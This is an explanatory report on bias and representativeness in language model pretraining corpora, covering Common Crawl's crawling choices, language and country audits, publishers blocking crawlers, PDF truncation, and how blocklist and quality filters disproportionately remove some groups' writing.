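# Bias and representativeness in language model pretraining data, and how to choose the sources

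## What training text is, and whom it could represent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, called a corpus. Recent corpora contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from web pages. The people who wrote those pages are not a cross-section of humanity, and some languages, countries, decades and opinions fill far more of the text than others. Researchers who study bias in pretraining data ask how large these imbalances are, where they come from and whether they affect the finished model. A developer who wants to correct them must first decide whom the text should represent.

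### From web page to trained model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for the open model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The process starts with the archive of Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose software follows links across the web and saves what it finds. By late 2023 the archive held about 250 billion pages and was growing by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024).

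A saved page is mostly code, menus and advertising, so the text has to be extracted first. After extraction, the Olmo team had 252.6 billion documents. They then used a series of rules to remove spam and pornography sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases. They also used a language identifier, a small program that guesses what language a page is in, to remove everything that was not English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of these were exact copies of others, and many more were near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers. Removing the copies left 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of the original number. Other recent pipelines make similarly large cuts. *CuraWeb* (2026), another English corpus, went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies alone. Filters also discard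 some groups' writing at higher rates than others'.

The next step is mixing, or choosing how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used the results to predict which blend would do best on a set of tests. The chosen blend raised the share of science and software pages well above their natural level. In the final mix, Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code about 7%, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. The best-graded pages could appear up to seven times. The researchers based these weights on test scores and did not factor in who had written the text.

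Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in the mix (nearly six trillion tokens for Olmo 3). Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, selected set, which for Olmo 3 is 100 billion tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code and question-answering. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is unreliable as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally is rewarded for good answers of its own.

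### Why the model picks up the corpus's proportions

At every position in the text, the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and charges a penalty of −log p. Suppose the words "The food was" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed 60 times by "delicious", 30 times by "expensive" and 10 times by "bland". A model that predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 pays an average penalty of 0.90 (with natural logarithms). A bolder model that predicts 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 gains a little on the sixty cases and loses heavily on the other forty, for an average of 1.21. No prediction beats the actual proportions. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give the general result: the penalty equals a constant plus the distance between the model's predictions and the text's true distribution,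 so it is lowest only where the two coincide. For a fixed corpus, the ideal prediction is a ratio of counts:

probability of a token after a context = (times the token follows that context) ÷ (times the context occurs)

Real models only partly match the statistics of their training text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared a family of open models with the counts in their own training text. The match was almost perfect on a fifth of the sampled contexts, and agreement generally improved with larger models and longer training. On other contexts the gap was sometimes wide, notably on common ones that many different words can follow. A model must also handle sentences that never occurred in its corpus, so there are no counts for it to match.

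Still, frequency has a strong effect on models, and it can exaggerate a majority. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on text that contained both a true version and one consistent false version. When 60% of the text was false, the models assigned a higher probability to the false version in 72.2% of test pairs. When 80% was false, they did so in 90.4%. A program that always outputs the most likely word also exaggerates the majority. In the restaurant example, it would write "delicious" every time, and its output would never reflect the ten bland dinners.

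### Representative of whom?

If the proportions in training text carry over to the model, a developer would like them to be representative. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) finds that people use the word for a typical case, for a miniature of the whole and for mere coverage of every group, and concludes that it "can rarely stand alone". Linguists reached a similar view while building much smaller corpora. Douglas Biber argued in 1993, in a paper excerpted in the teaching unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, that nobody can judge a corpus without first defining the population it samples. His example was the Brown corpus, whose compilers set out to represent English texts printed in the United States in 1961 and drew on the holdings of two libraries in Providence. Those holdings were an imperfect list of American print, but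 because the compilers had defined their population, a critic could say how the list fell short.

A web corpus has no such list behind it. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl tells users its archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. So the developer has to name a reference population, the group of people or texts that the corpus ought to represent. There are at least four candidates.

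A developer who copies the web's proportions to avoid judging who deserves space must still choose whether to count websites or pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in July 2026 English accounted for 49.6% of websites but 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl. Language models also write or edit a growing share of the web, so a corpus that copies it faithfully partly copies the output of earlier models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors, that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected.

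Another option is to count people instead of pages and weight each language by its number of speakers, but some widely spoken languages have too little text for this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that mC4, a multilingual web corpus, holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Even within one language, the text people read differs from the text they write. A few journalists have millions of readers, while many people hardly ever write anything long, and most of what they say leaves no text. A dataset can also cover a language but miss some of the places where people speak it. Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNLP*, point out that Spanish datasets often represent only some of the Spanish-speaking countries. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of a large open web corpus,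 finds the reverse, with plenty of text tied to the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa but at most 5% of it in those regions' own main languages other than English.

More often, developers implicitly try to represent the model's expected users. Albalak and colleagues state the common view that the best dataset is the one that most closely matches the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. There is good evidence that this matching works, but only narrowly. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) selected web documents whose word frequencies resembled those of seven tests. Scores on those tests rose as the match improved, while scores on four other tests showed no such trend.

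Choosing text to represent expected users is a problem because who those users are depends partly on earlier corpora. In a sample of 600 conversations from a public chatbot log, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found English in 76.3%, compared with an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian appeared once each. People have little reason to use a model in a language it handles badly, and *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that models were most factually accurate in English, followed by Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. A developer who fits the next corpus to current users may well perpetuate that pattern.

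The last candidate is people's considered moral views, meaning what they would endorse on reflection rather than what they post. These views matter for a model that gives advice, but the volume of text is a poor guide to them, because a few persistent writers can outweigh a majority who post nothing. No census of considered views exists, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. It is also unclear whether everyone's view should count equally. Chasalow and Levy recount how the US Department of Agriculture once estimated harvests by asking volunteers chosen for having better judgement than the average farmer. In the 1920s, after errors, it began asking farmers only about their own farms. Developers collecting moral opinions must also decide whether to sample typical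 people or those with good judgement.

### The representation ratio

When a candidate reference population can be counted, the representation ratio measures how well the corpus matches it. A group's ratio is its share of the corpus divided by its share of the reference population. A ratio of 1 means the group is represented proportionally, 2 means it has twice its proportional share, and 0.5 means it has half.

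Take an invented country with three languages, Northern, Coastal and Hill, and a corpus of 100 billion tokens that mirrors the country's web.

| | Northern | Coastal | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Share of the web | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| **Ratio to the web** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of speakers | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| **Ratio to speakers** | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
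| Share of expected users | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| **Ratio to expected users** | 0.89 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The four billion tokens of Hill could be the right amount, a fifth of it, or double it, depending on which reference the developer chooses. A developer who chose speakers would want 20 billion tokens and would have to use every document five times. That is about the limit, since Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than roughly four to seven times. A developer who chose expected users would cut Hill to two billion tokens.

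Real figures show the same pattern. English accounts for 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages, about 1.6 times its share of the world's internet users but 0.53 times its share of the chatbot log. Arabic accounts for 0.65% of pages, 0.13 times its share of internet users but about 4 times its share of the log. These numbers are rough because pages are not tokens, the counts come from different dates, and the log has only one Arabic conversation in 600. But each language is overrepresented relative to one reference and underrepresented relative to the other, and better counting would not settle which reference is right.

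### Three kinds of bias

The ratio detects only one kind of bias, the absence of people who belong to the reference population, so a group can have a ratio of 1 and still be portrayed badly in the text.

A group can appear in a corpus through description, when other people or a government supply much of the text about it or in its language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, to state media. State media pages, mostly from government-controlled outlets, make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese. A count of Uyghur pages would include the state media pages without distinguishing them from the rest.

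The remaining kind of bias concerns endorsement, or which values the text approves of. Chasalow and Levy discuss a case in which all three biases appear together. *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, became a bestseller, and newspapers treated it as a portrait of America. In its survey of schoolchildren, 66% of the boys answered "true" to the statement that the white race was the best on earth. The table omits Black pupils' answers, according to a note beneath it. Omitting them is a sampling fault, and portraying a typical American town without its growing Black population is a fault of description. Including those pupils would have helped with both faults but would not have changed the white boys' answers. Researchers call this kind of bias historical bias, and better sampling can't remove it, because even a perfect sample of 1920s opinion would contain such views.

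To counter biased endorsement, some people propose adding or favouring normative texts, which set out how people ought to act, such as laws, scriptures, works of ethics and codes of conduct. They also propose using AI constitutions, in which developers state the values and conduct their models should have, and synthetic documents that a language model writes to teach such content. All of these sources are small compared with a web crawl. A developer could mix them into pretraining or save them for midtraining, where the Olmo team prefers to put valuable sources that are too small to make a difference among trillions of tokens.

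## Auditing a web crawl: places, languages and sites

An audit of a corpus measures where its text comes from. The auditor ranks the websites by the number of tokens each supplies, estimates when and in which countries the pages appeared, measures each language's share of the text, and uses these shares to calculate representation ratios. Most of this takes little work for a web crawl, but web pages rarely record who wrote them or where, so nearly every step relies on a proxy, and some of the proxies are poor.

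### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's choice of pages is the first source of bias in many corpora. The organisation keeps a database of web addresses, which held 25 billion entries in August 2023, according to Baack, who interviewed its staff. Each month its software fetches the pages at a fraction of these addresses. Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages.

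In the early years other companies donated lists of addresses to visit. Since 2017 the software has instead ranked domains (a domain is a site's registered name, such as wikipedia.org) by their harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a domain from all the others:

harmonic centrality of a domain = sum, over every other domain, of 1 ÷ (number of links on the shortest path from that domain)

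Harmonic centrality gives a domain 1 point for every domain that links to it directly, half a point for every domain two links away, a third of a point for every domain three links away, and so on. If 400 domains link to a national newspaper and another 20,000 are two links away, the newspaper gets 10,400 points from them. A village paper with four direct links and 60 domains two links away gets 34. Harmonic centrality treats all domains alike, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality is better at keeping out spam.

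The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a high score and to take many pages from it. It also favours addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while, though about half the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one. It stops when it reaches the monthly quota. The director defended the quota by arguing that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. Baack objects that communities with a weak presence online also rank low, whatever the quality of their pages.

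This is one reason Baack rejects the common description of Common Crawl as a copy of the internet. The crawler takes only some of the pages on each domain, even on Wikipedia. It cannot get past a login, so it misses much of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, and Facebook has blocked it for years. Its computers are in the United States, so sites with several language versions tend to send it the English one. Nobody knows how large the web is, so nobody can work out what fraction the crawl covers. Skrenta (2026), Common Crawl's director, states an aim rather than a measurement in *Q2 2026 Update*, writing that the dataset "should be representative of the open web".

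In broad categories, the crawl resembles the part of the web that people visit. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared a billion tokens from the September 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites in Google's Chrome browser. The mix of languages and topics was similar, though the crawl had less pornography and more German. But two collections with the same proportion of news can take it from very different newspapers, so an audit starts with the sites.

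### Sites and dates

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the classic audit. It examines C4, an English corpus that Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. C4 has 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, which is small by today's standards, but the audit procedure works at any size.

When Dodge and colleagues ranked the sites by number of tokens, the largest was patents.google.com, and another patent site was in the top ten. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, the New York Times, Al Jazeera, several publishers of scientific papers and a stock-tipping site. Few of these were among the 25 most visited sites on the web. The audit also found 33.9 million tokens from US military websites.

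A list of sites can mislead readers about who wrote the text, though. Google's patent site carries patents from around the world and machine-translates foreign ones into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require a language other than English, so some of what looks like American technical English was written by, say, a Japanese inventor and translated by machine. Scanning software had also introduced errors into some older patents before they were translated.

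*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, wordpress.org and ebay.com among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl as of December 2025. Blogspot hosts a huge number of unrelated blogs, and a count by registered domain lumps them all together, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI datasets, explains in its guide to the crawl's index. An auditor has to look at the individual blogs to learn anything about who wrote them.

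A separate list for each language is also useful, because a few owners may supply much of a small language's text, as state media do in Uyghur. Russian state media also publish a lot, but there is so much other Russian text that they supply only 1.0% of the Russian pages in FineWeb-2, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*.

To estimate dates, Dodge and colleagues looked up a million of C4's addresses in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, and noted when the archive first saved each one. They dated 92% of the pages to the years 2011 to 2019, and a small share to the decade before. The archive had saved only about 65% of C4's addresses, sometimes many months after a page went up. The method also estimates when a page went up rather than when its text was written, so a Victorian novel uploaded in 2015 counts as text from 2015.

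### Countries

Dodge and colleagues took 175,000 web addresses and used a database to find which country each page's server was in. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India hosted 3.4% as many as the United States, or about 1.7% of the total. The other countries they picked out for their large English-speaking populations hosted very few pages.

| Server location | Pages relative to the US | Share of all pages | Approximate pages in the sample |
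|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 51.3% | 89,800 |
| India | 3.4% | 1.7% | 3,050 |
| Philippines | 0.1% | 0.05% | 90 |
| Pakistan | 0.06% | 0.03% | 54 |
| Nigeria | 0.03% | 0.015% | 27 |

Nigerians probably wrote more than 27 of these 175,000 pages, because the audit locates servers rather than authors. A blogger in Lagos who uses an American hosting company counts as American. Large sites also keep copies in several countries and send visitors the nearest one, so the result depends partly on where the auditor is. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a World Bank report, that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the world's data centre capacity and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. A method based on server locations will therefore assign almost no pages to poor countries, however much people there write. Server locations aren't enough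 to estimate the true Nigerian share of C4.

The other common stand-in is the ending of the web address, such as .in for India or .ng for Nigeria. According to Common Crawl, 42.4% of addresses in the March 2025 crawl had a country ending, while 55.4% had a general one such as .com, which isn't tied to a place. Country endings can mislead too, since software companies worldwide use .io, which belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen pages and looking for a postal address or a named author is slower but probably better than using either stand-in.

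### Languages

Language is easier to measure, because the evidence is in the text. Common Crawl runs the language detector CLD2 on every HTML page and publishes the share of pages by main language. For the March 2026 crawl, *M-GATE* (2026) gives English 41.06%, German 5.98%, Japanese 5.72% and Spanish 4.66%. German has about 135 million speakers and Spanish about 560 million, so German has more than five times as many pages per speaker. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* reports that in the July crawl Persian had 0.70% of pages, slightly more than Arabic, and Turkish had 1.35%.

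The table below turns such shares into representation ratios. The page and speaker shares come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which used a slightly earlier crawl. The estimates for the whole web come from *WWW State of Multilingualism*, which OBDILCI, a research group on internet languages, updated in April 2026.

| Language | Common Crawl pages | World's speakers | Ratio to speakers | Whole web (estimate) | Ratio to the web |
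|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 | 20.1% | 2.1 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 | 3.8% | 1.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 | 19.0% | 0.29 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 | 3.4% | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 7.7% | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 | 3.7% | 0.19 |

English gets about twice its share on either reference, but German and Japanese are even more overrepresented relative to their numbers of speakers. If OBDILCI is right, Common Crawl overrepresents English even relative to the web, so a developer who copies its proportions to stay neutral is not matching the web's actual mix of languages.

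How far to trust that column depends on what counts as a website's language. OBDILCI counts each language version of a site separately. It estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, which gives 1.6 versions per site. Among the million most visited sites, it puts English at 21.8%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only each site's main language, on a similar list of a million sites, and got 50.5%. The difference depends largely on whether a site with seven language versions counts once or seven times. The figure for Chinese is even less reliable. OBDILCI puts it at 19.0% of the whole web but 2.8% of the most visited sites, and says that its list of popular sites leans towards European languages.

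The detector adds its own errors. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, writes that it recognises 160 languages, while *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) counts 7,613 in the world. Pages in the rest get the wrong label or none. *M-GATE* warns that the published shares probably understate languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Assamese. Common Crawl has begun asking speakers of missing languages for links, but the statistics will not show better coverage if the detector cannot identify the pages.

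In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. Languages of wealthy countries had extensive coverage, while those of low- and middle-income countries had too little, even some with hundreds of millions of speakers. The economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler, who wrote the analysis, argues that this makes AI least accurate in places where information is already hard to get, and calls for investment in local text and AI development.

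In the August 2026 crawl, 122 of the detector's language codes each had less than 0.1% of the pages. Keenable's automatically generated report, *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, estimates that these languages have 1.6 to 1.8 billion native speakers, about a fifth of humanity. The estimate is very rough because the tool could trace speaker numbers to a source for only seven of the 122 codes, and those seven together cover 114 million people.

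The figures for individual languages are more certain. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers but only 0.0127% of the pages, or roughly 270,000 out of 2.14 billion. Its speakers are about 0.8% of the world's population, so its representation ratio is about 0.016. Amharic has around 35 million native speakers and about 100,000 pages. The 0.1% threshold is arbitrary, and Arabic is well above it but still underrepresented, with a ratio of only 0.17.

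### Sites that bar AI crawlers

Some text is missing because its publishers keep it out. A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may read. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied. In September 2025 the two researchers collected these files from the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% barred GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, and 9.5% barred Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, a quarter barred GPTBot.

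When publishers bar crawlers, they change the makeup of a corpus as well as its size, because some kinds of site bar them far more often than others. Only 4.0% of shopping sites barred GPTBot, compared with 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets. The rate also varied widely among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news organisations. Of the outlets it rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets barred it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

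The same study compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, a large English corpus made from Common Crawl. The share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share of hyperpartisan content rose, in relative terms, by 28.8% on the right and 18.6% on the left. One would expect these shifts if careful outlets block crawlers more often, but the comparison covers only two snapshots, and changes in what outlets published or in the crawler's route could also have contributed. The ratings are also one organisation's judgement. The evidence that careful outlets block crawlers more often is much stronger than the evidence on how far this has changed the corpora.

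Older text remains available because barring the crawler today does not delete earlier crawls. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that a classifier picked for educational value, and more than 20% of its pre-2024 tokens come from domains that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those pages. The losses therefore fall mainly on recent material, so a corpus may cover the events of 2019 through good newspapers and those of 2025 through worse ones. Ordinary quality scores do not measure this loss, and the share of FineWeb that the classifier would accept as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

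Some publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, let in OpenAI's crawlers but bar those of other companies. A developer who depends on Common Crawl may therefore get less high-quality journalism than one who can pay for it, and an audit of the public crawl will miss what OpenAI has licensed.

### Truncated PDF files

Common Crawl also lost text to a storage limit. Until March 2025 it kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of any file, which is plenty for a web page but often too little for a PDF. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) measured the loss on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, the only one for which someone had later downloaded the complete files. The limit had truncated 23.06% of the PDFs, but these were the long ones and held 63.08% of the text.

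Foppiano then cut the complete files at the same point and tried to extract text from what was left. A PDF usually keeps the table that tells software where to find each page near the end of the file, which is the part the limit removes. One common extraction tool recovered 11.4% of the text in the truncated files and another recovered 1.4%. The share of all PDF text lost is therefore:

63.08% × (1 − 0.114) ≈ 56% with the better tool, and 63.08% × (1 − 0.014) ≈ 62% with the worse one

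The better tool opened 98.9% of the truncated files without an error, but 72.4% of those yielded no text. A developer could easily miss this, because a log of files opened without an error would count the empty ones as successes.

Common Crawl has since raised the limit to five mebibytes. On the same files, the new limit would truncate 5.94% of documents and 30.19% of the text, and the tools recover little of that either. The files date from 2021, so the figures for a crawl made today may differ. Each further increase would help less, because a fixed limit keeps only a small part of the very largest files. Downloading the originals again works better, and FinePDFs, a large PDF corpus, recovered 53.5% of its truncated files this way.

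### Counting documents or tokens

At every step of an audit, the results depend on whether the auditor counts documents or measures the amount of text, and PDFs are an extreme case. Files of three pages or fewer make up 46.2% of Foppiano's collection but only 6.46% of its text, while files of more than fifty pages make up 5.0% of the collection and 53.5% of its text. Documents produced with TeX, the typesetting software that mathematicians and physicists favour, are 1.66% of the files and 4.05% of the tokens. PowerPoint slides are 2.24% of the files but only 0.82% of the tokens.

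Ordinary web pages vary less in length, but it still matters whether one counts documents or tokens. Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without its blocklist filter, which discards any page containing a listed word. The filter removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Common Crawl publishes its language shares by page, so they have the same weakness. If one language's pages are mostly short product listings and another's are long encyclopedia articles, the two may have equal page shares but a tenfold difference in text. Token counts can also mislead when languages are compared. Foppiano's counts depend on spaces between words, which Chinese and Japanese do not use.

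Tokens are the better unit for predicting what a model will learn, since the model trains on every one of them. Documents are often better for judging how many people a corpus represents, because a 300-page thesis is still the work of one person. Foppiano recommends that corpus builders publish both counts.

### What an outsider can check

All of these audits depended on access to the corpus or the crawl, and many developers give neither. Baack notes that OpenAI with GPT-4 and Meta with Llama 2 withheld details of their pretraining data for competitive reasons. Dodge and colleagues propose that anyone who builds a web corpus should document it at three levels:

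- **Metadata:** which domains the text comes from, when the pages appeared and where their servers are.
- **The text itself:** how much of it machines wrote, how it portrays different groups, and whether it contains the questions of the tests that will later grade the model. In C4 they found exact copies of anywhere from under 2% to over 50% of the inputs, depending on the test.
- **What the filters removed:** this requires the builder to keep the discarded text. Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 from before the cleaning, with 1.4 trillion tokens, so that others could compare it with the 156 billion that survived.

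Without such documentation, an outsider can still audit the raw data. Common Crawl's index has one row per page, with the domain, language, file type and date of the visit. Hugging Face's guide shows how to count all 2.19 billion rows of the April 2026 crawl in a few minutes, for a few cents. The index gives the size of each stored page but no token counts, and the number of times a domain appears doesn't measure how many people read it. An outsider can also read any site's robots.txt file, and Common Crawl posts the legal requests it receives from publishers who want to be left out. These sources help establish what a developer could have taken from the crawl, but not what the developer kept, how often the model was trained on it, or what other data went into the mix.

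Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. For scraped text, developers list the names of the crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the template, providers list the names of the domains but not the number of tokens from each. A summary of C4 in this form would have shown that patents.google.com was among its larger sources, but not that it was the largest.

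## Filtering the text and checking whom the filters remove

Developers discard most of the raw crawl before training, so an audit of it may describe text the model is never trained on. Their tools include blocklist filters, like the one used for C4, and quality filters, which are classifiers that keep documents resembling examples someone chose as good text. Neither kind selects pages by who wrote them, but both remove some groups' writing more often than others', so a group with a fair share of the crawl can end up with a small share of the corpus.

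### What the C4 blocklist removed

A blocklist filter discards a whole document if it contains any word on the list, even if that word occurs only once in 5,000 words or the page is a medical leaflet. C4 used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list contains slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex".

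Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that the list had excluded and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the documents. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The remaining 69% of documents were not mainly about sex, though some may have been abusive.

The researchers also checked 22 terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of removed documents that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

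The best-known result is that C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of those in a residual category. After filtering, 97.8% of C4 was in White-aligned English and 0.07% was in African American English.

These labels come from a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from US census figures on race and ethnicity and 60 million tweets with known locations. The model learns which words are associated with which population, and gives each document a probability for each of the four categories. Dodge and colleagues labeled each document with its most probable category. They did not try to identify who wrote the documents, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

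A classifier built from tweets can be very inaccurate on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts in the filtered C4 that did show the dialect, the speakers thought 51% were probably not written by a native speaker, and most of those looked machine-made.

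The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, and nobody knows the rate for pages that speakers would recognise as their own. Using the same classifier, Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents with that vocabulary before the blocklist was applied and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%, so the gap with White-aligned English is at least repeatable. They also found that the blocklist removed many texts that the speakers considered stereotyped or unfit for a model to produce.

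### How a quality filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Collect a set of good examples, such as Wikipedia articles, and an equal number of random pages from the crawl.
2. Turn each document into a list of numbers that reflects its words and subject.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. For any new document it gives a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the document came from the good set.
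4. Score the crawl and keep the documents above a threshold.

With a perfect classifier, the score depends only on how common a kind of document is in each set:

score = share of the good set ÷ (share of the good set + share of the crawl)

"High quality" here means more common in the good set than in the crawl. Suppose film reviews make up 2% of the good set and 0.5% of the crawl. They score 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If recipes make up 0.5% of the good set and 2% of the crawl, they score 0.2, however well written they are.

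RedPajama's developers set the threshold for their open corpus at a score of 0.25, while OpenAI sampled documents for GPT-3 at random, giving high scorers a better chance. The choice of threshold strongly affects how much text remains. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, uses grades from 0 to 5. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum grade of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. The stricter minimum therefore discards 91% of the text, and the looser one 64%.

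Developers choose the classifier's examples of good text and its threshold by training small models and comparing their test scores. Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, says it counts data as lower quality if it lowers a model's performance. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually improved accuracy on school science questions. But it often made the models worse at predicting the good examples, because the classifier selects text for how much it differs from the ordinary web as well as how closely it resembles the examples.

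### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. As examples of high-quality text, they used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The classifier distinguished this text from 240 million words of Common Crawl with 91.7% accuracy.

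They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used each school's postcode to link its paper to census data, so they could compare places without data on individual pupils. After averaging the scores for each paper, they ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

| Difference between two schools | Change in average score |
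|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
| 17 points more adults with a degree | +1 point |
| Home values twice as high | +1 point |
| Four times as many pupils | +1.2 points |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest on the 0 to 100 scale, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 12.5 points between a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and one in a fully rural county where 20% do, if the urban school also has home values four times as high and four times as many pupils. However, all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample covers only schools that used one company's website template. The study measured scores, so the number of articles a developer would lose depends on the threshold.

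Subject matter had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

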